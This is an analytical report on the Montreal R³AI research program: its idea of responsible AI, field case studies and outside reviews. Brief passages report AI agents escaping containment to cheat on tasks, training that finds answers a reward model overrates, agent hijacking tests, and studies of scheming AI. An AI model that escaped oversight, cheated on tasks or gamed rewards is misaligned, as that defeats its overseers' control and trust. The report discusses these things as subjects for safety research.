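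The advice is based on a discussion among five specialists, mostly in law, led by Ann-Frances Cameron of HEC Montréal. IVADO expanded the discussion into a publication with CIFAR and CEIMIA and credits CFREF for support, which ties the text directly to the R³AI grant. Régis took part in the discussion and sat on the editorial committee that approved the result, so the approval was not an independent review. The text is expert opinion, and boards are not required to follow it.

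### The working definition of "responsible"

These outputs give a clearer idea of what "responsible AI" means in the program than its official definitions do.

| Output | Main harms | Who should act | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for political parties | Deception of voters, misuse of personal data | Parties | Consent, labels, limits on deepfakes |
| Report on intimate images | Sexual abuse, loss of privacy | Governments, police, courts, platforms | Enforcement, faster removal, support for survivors |
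| Purchasing guide | Environmental damage | Public bodies | Questions about need, contract terms, measurement |
| Advice to boards | Poorly managed business risks | Directors, policymakers | Education, oversight, clearer policy |
| Governance cluster | Over-trust, loss of skills, misinformation | Employers, health organizations, regulators | Tools for compliance and safe adoption |
| Ethics cluster | Discrimination, exclusion | Researchers, organizations, affected communities | Ethics training, joint research, self-defense tools |

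In practice, this part of R³AI treats AI as "responsible" if the people and organizations that use it are open about using it, consider its effects on others and answer for the consequences. Because this definition is mostly about human conduct, two political parties could use the same model, one responsibly and the other not. IVADO's *Resource Directory* also focuses on what people do with AI, with guides for cities and public administrations and advice on turning AI research into start-ups.

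Companies that train AI models are only a small part of this definition, and loss of control is almost absent from it. The governance cluster includes frontier models in its governance axis, but no project title in either cluster mentions them. The code for political parties mentions neither frontier models nor loss of control, and neither is among the main recommendations IVADO announced for the other three texts. Jiang's work on rare failures and Dessureault's tests of alignment are the closest to these topics, and both could be useful for severe risks even if they start with milder ones.

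### Present harms and severe risks

Progress on harms that people already face is easier to measure, as with the safety cluster's short-term work. These harms are also urgent. A teenager whose classmates have put her face into a sexual video needs someone to take it down now, whatever happens with superintelligence. Quebec's parties, agencies and boards can also change their own conduct, but they have little say in how a company in California trains its models.

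But these remedies mostly assume that a person decides what an AI system does and can be held responsible for it. Courses for directors and labels would not have stopped the agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, in incidents Bengio cited in September 2026. Institutions also tend to improve their rules after something has gone wrong. That can work for misleading election videos, because the new rules can be in place for the next election. If people lost control of a very powerful system, there might be no chance to improve the rules afterwards, so researchers would have to study the danger before it harmed anyone.

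Experience with one kind of AI risk plausibly helps an organization deal with others. A board that has learned to ask about biased hiring software can also ask about an agent with access to the company's bank accounts, and a buyer who demands energy figures can also demand safety tests. But someone has to think to ask the new questions. The 48 purchasing practices are about the environment, so a hospital could follow all of them and still buy an agent that leaks patient records.

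A stronger defense is that the work is divided. R³AI has a separate safety cluster, Régis co-directs CIFAR's safety program, and a purchasing guide doesn't have to cover every danger. But the safety cluster would need the governance cluster's help to work out who may release an agent, which tests must come first or who can order a recall, and none of the governance cluster's project titles mentions those questions for frontier models. Both clusters could easily leave them unstudied. Khomh belongs to both and is working on the toolbox for experiments in governance, so researchers are most likely to take up the questions in that project.

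## Case studies from health, environment, supply chains and science

Half of R³AI's ten clusters apply AI to a particular field: health, the environment, supply chains, chemistry or neuroscience. Many of the results IVADO presents for these fields come from work that began before the clusters existed, so they are better evidence of the researchers' ability than of R³AI's effect. Only one of the main cases, a model that screens hospital patients for organ donation, includes error rates, and those come from a single hospital.

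### Results from an earlier program

Much of the credit for these case studies belongs to PRF3, a research funding program that IVADO launched in 2021, two years before it won the R³AI grant. PRF3 teams began submitting their results in December 2024. IVADO's 2023–24 annual report presents PRF3 among the programs that support its R³AI vision, so it is easy to credit the R³AI grant by mistake.

The two programs also share leaders. Michaël Chassé, Nadia Lahrichi and An Tang led PRF3's health project and now co-lead the health cluster. Leaders of the forest and supply chain projects also went on to co-lead clusters.

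| Result | Origin | Related work under R³AI |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for organ donors | Hospital research, under way by 2020 | "Compass" project in the health cluster |
| Forest maps from drone images | PRF3 | Identification of tropical trees, regrowth after fires |
| Evacuation plans for forest fires | PRF3 | Forecasting and transport planning |
| Search for antibiotics | PRF3, then a separate C$21 million grant | Prediction, generation and testing of molecules |

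### Screening for organ donors

Canadian hospitals miss many potential organ donors because staff have to recognize and refer them in time. Chassé, an intensive care doctor at the Université de Montréal hospital (CHUM), and colleagues built a neural network to flag these patients from routine laboratory results.

Sauthier, Bouchakri and colleagues, including Chassé, presented an early version in 2020. They used the records of 19,717 intensive care patients at CHUM from 2012 to 2019, of whom 392 were donors or potential donors. One network learned to compress the results of 105 kinds of laboratory test over time. Another used the compressed results to separate donors from other patients. For comparison, they built a logistic model, which multiplies each test's latest value by a weight and adds up the results.

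The researchers counted some patients as potential donors even though staff had never referred them and reviewers only found them later in the charts. This was a good choice because a model trained only on referred patients might have learned to repeat the staff's omissions.

Three measures describe how well such a model works. Sensitivity is the share of donors it flags, and specificity is the share of non-donors it doesn't flag. Both depend on the cutoff score for flagging a patient. The AUC, or area under the curve, doesn't depend on that cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen donor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-donor, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

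Suppose two donors score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other patients score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The donor has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. With a cutoff of 0.5, sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 67%. Lowering the cutoff to 0.3 raises sensitivity to 100% without changing specificity.

| Source | AUC of neural network | AUC of logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, 2020 | 0.950 (0.923–0.974) | 0.947 (0.917–0.973) |
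| Published study, 2023 | 0.966 (0.949–0.981) | 0.940 (0.908–0.969) |
| IVADO's slides, October 2024 | 0.948 (0.912–0.973) | 0.941 (0.905–0.970) |

*Uncertainty intervals in parentheses.*

On the slides, the network correctly ranks only seven more of every 1,000 pairs than the other model, and the two intervals overlap almost completely. The overlap doesn't prove that the models are equally good. Because both scored the same patients, an interval for the difference between them would be a better test, but a gap of 0.007 would be small even if it were real. IVADO also gives sensitivities of 83.8% and 82.7%, a difference of one patient if the test set had about 78 donors, as in 2020. The slides match neither of the earlier sets of results and may come from an intermediate version of the model.

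The published study gives stronger evidence for the network. According to the abstract in *Spotlight paper in Nature Scientific Reports*, from the Canadian Donation and Transplantation Research Program, both models had a sensitivity of about 84% and a specificity of about 93% at the chosen cutoff. The network's main advantage was that it stayed accurate across subgroups of donors and in a simulation of future use, while the logistic model got worse in rarer subgroups and in the simulation.

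So the network is more robust, at least within one hospital. But the logistic model is easier to explain, because a doctor can read its weights. R³AI's goals favor different models and don't determine which to use. For a tool that only prompts a doctor to look again, robustness probably matters more.

A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. If donors were as common as in the 2020 records, 1,000 intensive care patients would include about 20. A model with the published sensitivity and specificity would flag 17 of them and 69 other patients, so only one flag in five would be correct. Donors made up a much larger share of the 2020 test set, about 12%, because the researchers had used most of the non-donors to train the first network. At that share, 62% of flags would be correct. Staff who expected the higher figure might soon stop trusting the alerts.

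No test of this model at another hospital seems to have been published. Laboratory data depend partly on what doctors choose to order, so the network could have learned ordering habits particular to CHUM, as the pneumonia model learned to recognize a portable scanner. Chassé told CDTRP that such models were not ready for clinical use and needed further testing on new patients at several hospitals. CDTRP's *Résultats du Concours 2024 de subventions pour l'innovation en recherche du PRDTC* describes a grant to Chassé to test the model in real conditions, but only in CHUM's own intensive care unit.

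Other teams have gone further with different tools. The Chinese study *多中心机器学习构建预测潜在器官捐献者的模型与决策曲线验证研究* built and checked its models on 2,000 patients from five hospitals, then tested them on 300 from another. *Identification of patients at high risk for brain death* followed patients screened by an automated tool called DETECT. Of the 54 patients DETECT flagged, 30 died in neurocritical care and seven of those became donors, while 12 went on to rehabilitation. An alert about donation can therefore concern someone who will recover, so hospitals would have to make sure it didn't influence treatment. Chassé also said the ethics of such alerts needed more study.

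According to the health cluster's slides, IVADO's first two funding programs showed that models were feasible in one group of patients, PRF3 was meant to make them work across a network of hospitals, and R³AI is meant to make them trustworthy, fair and useful in the whole health system. IVADO's *Program 3* describes the PRF3 stage, a C$1.2 million project on models used on a different population from the one they were trained on. The published donor model is still at the first of these three stages, although IVADO's *Healthcare systems* lists its successor, Compass, as an R³AI project.

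The cluster's grant rules don't require much more. IVADO's *Call for participation Regroupement 8* (2026) offered up to C$25,000 per project. Its two criteria were how well a proposal fit the cluster's program and how much it differed from existing projects. Applicants had to address diversity, equity and inclusion, but they weren't specifically asked for a test at a second hospital. The application requirements therefore reflect the program's aim of responsible AI more than its aim of robust AI. The cluster plans a framework for assessing the quality of models, which could correct this.

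### Mapping forests with drones

Forest ecologists can't avoid the problem of new conditions, because a model trained in one forest will be used in others with different species, seasons and light. The environment cluster explicitly organizes its AI research around the three Rs. IVADO lists the main obstacles as too few labeled images, more data from the Global North than elsewhere, a changing climate, and rare species that hardly appear in the data.

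A drone takes thousands of photographs of the canopy, and a model identifies the trees in them. If researchers train the model on half the photographs from one flight and test it on the other half, the test images will show trees near those in the training images, photographed on the same day. Testing the model on a whole forest left out of training is harder and more useful.

The new forest may also contain species that weren't in the model's training data. Suppose a model was trained on 200 species in Panama, and 60% of the trees in a Brazilian forest belong to other species. The model can identify at most 40% of the trees correctly, and it will misname every unfamiliar one unless it can answer "unknown".

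Rare species cause a different problem. Suppose 900 of 1,000 trees belong to ten common species and the other 100 to 40 rare ones. A model that recognizes just the ten common species correctly identifies 90% of the trees but only 20% of the species. That might be accurate enough for a company estimating the amount of wood, but not for a biologist measuring diversity.

Étienne Laliberté of Université de Montréal and Tegan Maharaj, who is also in the safety cluster, have a project that uses herbarium specimens, dried plants that botanists have collected and named, to address the shortage of labels. A pressed leaf looks very different from a treetop seen from above, so the model has to adapt by learning features common to both.

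IVADO listed several original aims for the cluster, including sending drones where they would most reduce "epistemic" uncertainty, the kind that comes from a lack of data. Another flight may help if a model can't tell two species apart because it was trained on few examples, but it won't help if their treetops look identical in every photograph. In that case, someone may have to collect leaf samples to identify the trees.

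The best-known result came from PRF3. IVADO says the team's combination of AI and drones contributed to Limelight Rainforest's victory in XPRIZE Rainforest, an international competition, in Brazil in 2024. Two researchers also founded a company, Rubisco AI. The win is evidence that outside judges valued the work, but it doesn't establish the models' error rate in an unfamiliar forest or separate the Montreal models' contribution from the rest of Limelight Rainforest's entry.

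The other two Rs, which here mean learning causes and considering affected communities, are harder to assess. Oliver Sonnentag of Université de Montréal and Christopher Pal are studying how vegetation grows back after fires, partly to support Indigenous stewardship of land. Judging that part of the project would require finding out whether the communities could use the results and had a say in what the researchers measured, which a more accurate map wouldn't show.

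### Planning evacuations from forest fires

In the supply chain cluster, "robust" applies to decisions as well as models. Erick Delage, Yossiri Adulyasak and Emma Frejinger led a PRF3 project that produced evacuation plans for events such as forest fires, accounting for road congestion. Their partners included Quebec's forest fire agency, the Canadian Forest Service and local authorities in Chibougamau, Sept-Îles and Lebel-sur-Quévillon. According to IVADO's annual report, the team checked its tools with real data. The report doesn't include figures for how much time the tools would save.

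An invented example shows why a good forecast isn't enough. A town can evacuate by highway in 4 hours or by a forest road in 6. There is a 20% chance that the fire will close the highway, in which case people will have to turn back and the evacuation will take 12 hours. The average time by highway is

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 hours

so a planner who minimizes the average will choose the highway. But if the fire could reach the town in 8 hours, that plan has a 20% chance of leaving people in its path. The forest road is slower in most cases and safer in the one that matters.

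The 20% chance is uncertain, and above 25% the forest road is better even on average. If the planner knows only that the chance is between 10% and 40%, a robust method would assume 40%, the worst value, which makes the highway's average 7.2 hours. The decision then depends largely on how wide the range is, and too wide a range would make planners needlessly cautious.

Forecast errors can also occur together. If a town's two roads each have a 10% chance of closing and the closures are independent, the town has a 1% chance of losing both. If the roads would close only in the same fire, the chance is 10%. Lijun Sun of McGill is involved in a current project, part of IVADO's *Supply chains and mobility systems*, to model such correlations in very large forecasts.

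On its slides, the cluster argues that researchers traditionally treat prediction, optimization and the final decision separately, and that this fails under uncertainty. People may ignore a recommendation, and acting on it may create a situation for which there are no data. An evacuation plan can face both problems. Ordinary traffic records don't show what happens when a whole town leaves at once, and a plan that reassigns roads every ten minutes may be optimal on a computer but impossible for the police to carry out. The stable, understandable solutions that the cluster prefers would be easier to put into practice.

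R³AI has continued this line of research on a small scale. IVADO (2025) offered C$40,000 per project toward one postdoctoral fellow for a year if the work combined machine learning with operations research, the mathematics of planning. That condition changes how researchers build projects, because a team that only improved a forecast wouldn't qualify.

### Molecules and materials

The molecules cluster uses a model to predict which molecules might kill bacteria and a generator to propose new ones, then improves the model with laboratory results. It plans a similar process for battery materials. IVADO's *Accelerating pandemic response through AI* (2024) reports a C$21 million federal grant to the cluster's co-leader, Yves Brun, for antibiotic discovery, and the annual report traces that project to PRF3. The grant is about seven times the cluster's estimated share of R³AI funding, assuming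 an equal split among clusters, so the project's findings can't all be credited to R³AI.

A search like this tends to find the predictor's mistakes. Good cases are so rare, as with organ donors, that even a low error rate can produce more false hits than real ones. Chatbot developers have a similar problem when training finds answers that a reward model overrates. Chemists can catch the error with a laboratory test, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether an AI system's advice is honest and wise.

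### The neuroscience cluster's change of direction

As IVADO first described it, the neuroscience cluster would use conscious thought as a model for AI, then test the resulting algorithms in fields such as health care and supply chains. This plan fits the grant summary's goal of narrowing the gap between AI and human intelligence.

By October 2024 the cluster's main goal had changed to building "the world's first multimodal foundation model for neuroscience", a large model trained on many kinds of brain and behavioral data that researchers could adapt to particular tasks. IVADO's *Foundation models for neuroscience* gives examples such as detecting sleep disorders and predicting how well an epilepsy treatment will work. The new goal is mostly to use AI to advance neuroscience, while the original plan put at least as much emphasis on using neuroscience to improve AI.

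The two plans overlap in one of the cluster's three research axes, which covers inductive biases, assumptions built into a model that help it learn from less data. Knowledge of the brain can suggest such assumptions, and IVADO hopes they will lead to more brain-like models. If a design based on the visual system needed 250 hours of recordings to match what an ordinary network learns from 1,000, that would show that the design suits brain data. To show that it narrows the gap with human intelligence, researchers would also have to test it on other problems, such as causal reasoning in an unfamiliar setting.

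All six of the cluster's listed projects develop foundation models or data for them. One, on magnetic recordings of brain activity, also aims to study higher-order cognition, which is close to the original interest in conscious thought. In September 2026, IVADO (2026) offered grants of up to C$25,000 for short projects on tools and datasets for such models, but not on inductive biases. Cluster member Guillaume Lajoie leads the project on psychedelic drugs and language models, but IVADO funded it separately as an exploratory project.

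The new goal makes sense because neuroscience datasets are often small, few laboratories know how to train large models, and the cluster plans to release its model and code openly. But it isn't what was promised in the grant summary, and a successful model of brain data wouldn't by itself make AI more robust or better at reasoning.

### What AI safety researchers could use

The case studies are most useful to safety as practice with conditions that differ from the training data. A safety team could ask how a model handles unfamiliar inputs, as the forest researchers ask what a model does with an unknown species. It could also choose an agent's permissions based on the worst plausible outcome instead of the average, as a planner does when choosing a road.

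The supply chain cluster also lists conformal prediction, a way to attach a margin of error to almost any model, among its links with the machine learning cluster. Suppose a model has forecast travel times for 99 trips it wasn't trained on. Researchers sort the errors by size and use the 90th smallest as the margin for the next forecast. If the next trip takes place under the same conditions as those 99, the true time will fall within the margin at least 90% of the time. This guarantee, like the statistical ones Pascal Germain studies, doesn't cover unfamiliar conditions, such as a fire unlike any before.

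The cases offer little evidence about general-purpose models. The donor network produces a score for one decision. It can't send an email or pursue a plan, and nothing would lead it to behave differently in a test. Its designers also know what a mistake looks like, whereas an agent with access to a hospital's computers could fail in ways that nobody thought to measure. Better results on forests or roads wouldn't show that a language model is honest, so these clusters don't belong in the middle estimate of safety spending.

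The health cluster may come closer. It now plans to use foundation models that combine several types of medical data, and its projects include CardioGPT, a generative model for cardiology. If researchers tested such a model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, they could see whether its errors stayed within known bounds or were of a new kind.

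## Outside reviews of the program and its funder

Experts from outside IVADO assessed R³AI before it won its grant, and the funder requires another assessment midway through the program. Both cover R³AI as a whole, so safety research is at most a small part of them. The published reviews concern the federal fund or Canadian research funding in general.

### The selection of 2023

According to the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *2022 Competition*, 33 institutions sent letters of intent and asked for a total of C$3.5 billion. The fund invited 26 of them to submit full proposals, interviewed 18 and made 11 awards.

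The Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *Guidelines for Selection Board Members* list three criteria: scientific merit and the capacity to lead internationally, strategic relevance to Canada, and the quality of the implementation plan. International experts wrote reviews of each proposal's scientific strategy, and a multidisciplinary panel then rated the proposals on all three criteria. The selection board could change the ratings for relevance and implementation but not for science. A proposal had to "fully satisfy" every criterion to be eligible for funding, so R³AI must have met at least that standard. The panel and the board compared proposals in fields as different as AI, RNA medicine and Arctic shipping, so most of the specialist judgment on R³AI probably came from the written reviews.

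Reviewers assessed equity, diversity and inclusion (EDI) under two of the criteria. They considered EDI in the research design, where relevant, as part of scientific merit, so a plan to train a medical model on data mostly from men could lower the scientific rating. Under implementation, they judged how the applicants would develop an EDI action plan, which was due within a year of the grant's start.

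This process is good evidence that experts thought the proposal was strong, but weak evidence about safety research. IVADO probably added the safety cluster after the award, so the reviewers probably never assessed it as a separate subject. The fund's rules may also have favored established fields, since its stated aim was to support existing strengths, not to develop capacity where there was "emerging potential", and AI safety was still a small field in 2022.

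The fund's competition page gives the amount, partners and a short description for each winner, but no ratings. Under the guidelines, applicants receive the reviewers' comments without the reviewers' names. Université de Montréal should therefore have the assessment of R³AI and could publish it. The comments might be useful to outsiders, since the board could point out risks and suggest milestones to monitor.

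### The 2021 evaluation of the fund

The federal government evaluates the Canada First Research Excellence Fund every five years. The first evaluation, *Evaluation of the Canada First Research Excellence Program (CFREF)* (2021), covers April 2015 to March 2019, so it does not cover R³AI. Evaluators from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, which administers the fund, carried it out with a consulting firm, so it is independent of IVADO but not of the funder.

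The evaluators reviewed documents and grant holders' reports, interviewed people who knew the program, and surveyed core team members from all 18 grants made by then. For the five grants from the first competition, they also did case studies and used the results of midterm reviews. IVADO's first grant, from 2016, was one of the largest in the second competition. The survey and overall totals therefore include it, but the most detailed evidence, which comes from the first competition, does not.

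The evaluators concluded that the fund was still relevant and that grant holders had largely met their immediate goals, such as setting up governance and attracting researchers. It was too early to judge long-term results. Three of their findings are useful for thinking about R³AI:

- Roughly midway through their terms, grant holders had spent only 23% of C$1.2 billion. Some needed two-year extensions.
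- Universities and their partners had secured half of the C$1.3 billion they had promised.
- Indigenous people made up 0.5% of participants and people with disabilities 2%.

R³AI's slow start was ordinary by the first of these standards. At the same rate, it would have spent about C$29 million by the middle of its term. But a delay probably does more harm in AI than in most fields, because the models a team planned to study may be obsolete by the time the work starts. The second finding is a reason to ask how much of the C$446 million IVADO expects from its partners has arrived.

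The evaluators recommended closer attention to EDI and early-career researchers, continued tracking of spending, better reporting and more guidance for applicants. If participation didn't improve, they wanted the fund to consider EDI targets. They also proposed a report at the end of each grant on its results and likely legacy, partly because they doubted that universities could keep their programs going without the money. Such a report would be valuable for R³AI, whose grant can't be renewed. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council's *Audit of Canada First Research Excellence Fund* (2021) is a separate internal audit that also predates R³AI.

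### Annual reports and the midterm review

Grant holders report to the Canada First Research Excellence Fund every year. According to the fund, the reports for 2025–26 were due on September 30, 2026. *Updates from TIPS* (2025), a set of slides from the Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat, describes how that office, which runs the fund, uses the reports. The data tables help it evaluate the fund as a whole, and the budget projections show whether each program still needs its money. The office uses the written answers to give feedback but not to judge progress or compare programs, so its acceptance of an annual report is not a favorable review.

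The midterm review is the main test, and all 11 programs from the 2022 competition must undergo it. Each had to submit a report in March 2026. A separate panel visits and assesses each program, a board checks that the 11 reviews are balanced, and a steering committee makes the final decision. In earlier rounds, reviewers could recommend changes to a program's scientific strategy as well as its management.

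The panels measure progress against a performance measurement plan from the original application. According to the Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *Performance and Financial Reporting*, the targets in this plan should be ambitious. However, the secretariat asked grant holders to refine their targets, indicators and baselines in the annual reports due in September 2025, only six months before the midterm reports. This makes sense for a program on AI, because a plan written in 2022 could easily have missed important subjects. IVADO could have used the revision to add targets for safety research, but a grant holder could also replace a target that it was about to miss. The panels can compare the two versions of the plan because they receive the original application, and the public would need both versions to do the same.

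It isn't clear whether the steering committee has made its decision on R³AI or whether anyone will publish it. The Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *Midterm review panel members* names the reviewers for the two earlier competitions. IVADO called for second-phase clusters in June 2026, three months after the midterm report was due, but it had to plan for 2027 anyway, so the call isn't evidence that the review went well.

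IVADO's annual reports, such as those for 2022–23 and 2023–24, are public and contain useful figures on budgets and hiring. But IVADO chose what to include, and the reports do not replace the panel's findings.

### The parliamentary study of funding criteria

In September 2026, a House of Commons committee published a report on whether the criteria for federal research grants help or harm research. Equity, diversity and inclusion (EDI) was the most disputed subject. The report matters to R³AI because EDI is both a condition of its grant and part of what IVADO means by "responsible".

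*Evidence Number 006* (2025), from the Standing Committee on Science and Research, records a hearing at which Conservative MP Tony Baldinelli put critics' arguments to the heads of the funding agencies. These included the argument that science should depend only on merit and Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that Canada's policies drive researchers away. Ted Hewitt, president of the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, replied that nobody gets a grant for belonging to a group and that leaving out some viewpoints makes science worse. He also asked for evidence that researchers were leaving.

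Baldinelli then asked how dropping the requirement of a first-class average for a doctoral scholarship could improve research. Paul Hébert, who heads the health research agency, answered that the main problem was a lack of money, which left exceptional proposals unfunded. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the question. Hébert's stronger point was that equity matters a great deal in research on health services and perhaps less in work with test tubes.

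The best evidence on each side came from a hearing in a separate study, recorded in the Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence Number 026* (2026). Azim Shariff, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, described an experiment on demographic quotas for federal research chairs. People who learned about the quotas trusted the university's research less, and the effect was almost the same for liberals and conservatives. He added that quotas shrink the pool of candidates, but said both points applied only to that policy. In answer to an MP's question, he said that equity hires do not produce poorer research.

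Arif Babul, an astrophysicist at the University of Victoria, argued that ignoring identity doesn't make a competition fair if its measures of merit carry old biases forward. In an invented example, 20 of 100 men and 10 of 100 equally able women win an early prize. A second committee later gives awards to half of the people with a prize and a tenth of the others. It chooses 18 men (10 + 8) and 14 women (5 + 9), even though it treats people with the same record identically. This is a good argument for checking how committees measure merit, but it doesn't show that a quota is the best remedy.

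The committee made recommendations on both sides of the dispute. According to Active History's *Citation Needed* (2026), it recommended that the three agencies remove all references to EDI from the process of awarding grants (Recommendation 13), and the next four recommendations are similar. In Recommendations 18 to 20, it called for compulsory EDI training, EDI principles in the design of research projects, and incentives for inclusive teams. Liberal members dissented to defend EDI, and Conservative members dissented to condemn it. According to Gillmore's *Ban diversity quotas in federal research funding, parliamentary committee says* (2026), the Bloc Québécois also dissented and wanted the recommendations in favor of EDI removed.

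The *Active History* author, who openly supports EDI, complained that the report gives critics about twelve pages and defenders seven, although the two sides had similar numbers of witnesses. The government had not responded by mid-October. The argument continued in the magazine *University Affairs*. In *Committee's EDI recommendations are based on flawed logic*, Austin and Hoare (2026) defended a more inclusive idea of excellence. In *EDI has no place in research funding decisions*, Copeland (2026) agreed with the committee's call to ban identity-based targets and criteria.

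If the government adopted Recommendation 13, the change would mainly affect future competitions, since R³AI already has its grant. It might also affect the EDI part of later reviews, depending on how the agencies applied it. Shariff's evidence on quotas is relevant to whom IVADO hires, but not to whether its AI systems work equally well for everyone they affect. If the agencies removed every reference to EDI, reviewers might no longer have to ask whether a diagnostic model misses more cases in women than in men.

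### Criticism of IVADO itself

The parliamentary debate was about federal policy and shouldn't count as criticism of R³AI. The study by Colleret and Gingras is closer to the subject, but it dates from 2020. It described a small circle of people who promoted AI to governments and then managed the money. It isn't clear whether anyone has published a detailed critique of R³AI, or whether IVADO has replied to one.

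Colleret and Gingras's concern still applies in one respect, because several people who have directed R³AI's science also belong to clusters that it funds. This overlap isn't evidence of favoritism, since Montreal's leading AI researchers are the obvious people both to direct such a program and to receive its funding. But it makes outside review more important, particularly for the second phase, in which clusters compete for money.

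### What an outside reviewer would need

Several of IVADO's claims seem to rest only on its own statements, including those about the size of the partners' contributions, the successful check of its evacuation tools against real data, and its commitment to AI safety research since it was founded. Other claims are easier to check. The Quebec legislature's support for the code on elections is on the public record, and other teams can rerun *SafeArena*, the test of harmful web agents, although R³AI may not have paid for it.

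To judge the safety work, a reviewer would need to know what each project spent and which results the money paid for. The reviewer would also need targets that a team can't meet just by relabeling its work. The targets below are invented, but their headings come from the fund's performance measurement plan.

| | Weak target | Better target |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted outcome | More safety research | Web agents that are harder to hijack |
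| Indicator | Papers that mention AI safety | Attacks that succeed and harmless tasks completed, both measured by another team |
| Baseline, 2026 | 10 a year | 40% of attacks, 80% of tasks |
| Reported outcome, 2030 | 30 a year | 15% of attacks, 78% of tasks |

As in *SafeArena*, the harmless tasks keep a useless agent from looking safe. But the reviewer shouldn't credit the team with the full 25-percentage-point improvement. If a typical agent in 2030 fell for 25% of attacks without the team's defense, general progress would account for 15 points and the defense for 10.

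R³AI's own contribution is harder to isolate, because many of its researchers were studying safety before the program and have other grants. If, for example, members of the safety cluster went from 10 safety papers a year to 30, while similar researchers elsewhere went from 10 to 25, the program would account for at most about five of the 20 extra papers. It might account for fewer if IVADO had picked researchers whose output was already growing fastest.

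Shariff warned the parliamentary committee that heavy paperwork can push scientists toward cautious projects, and recommended that any monitoring body publish overall trends instead of singling out individual grants. That advice is sensible for a national system with thousands of grants, but less so for a cluster with twelve projects, where the details matter most.

Loss of control has no success rate to measure, so a reviewer would have to judge the quality of the tests. For the replications of studies on scheming AI, for example, the team could ask both skeptics and believers to approve the design before anyone saw the results.
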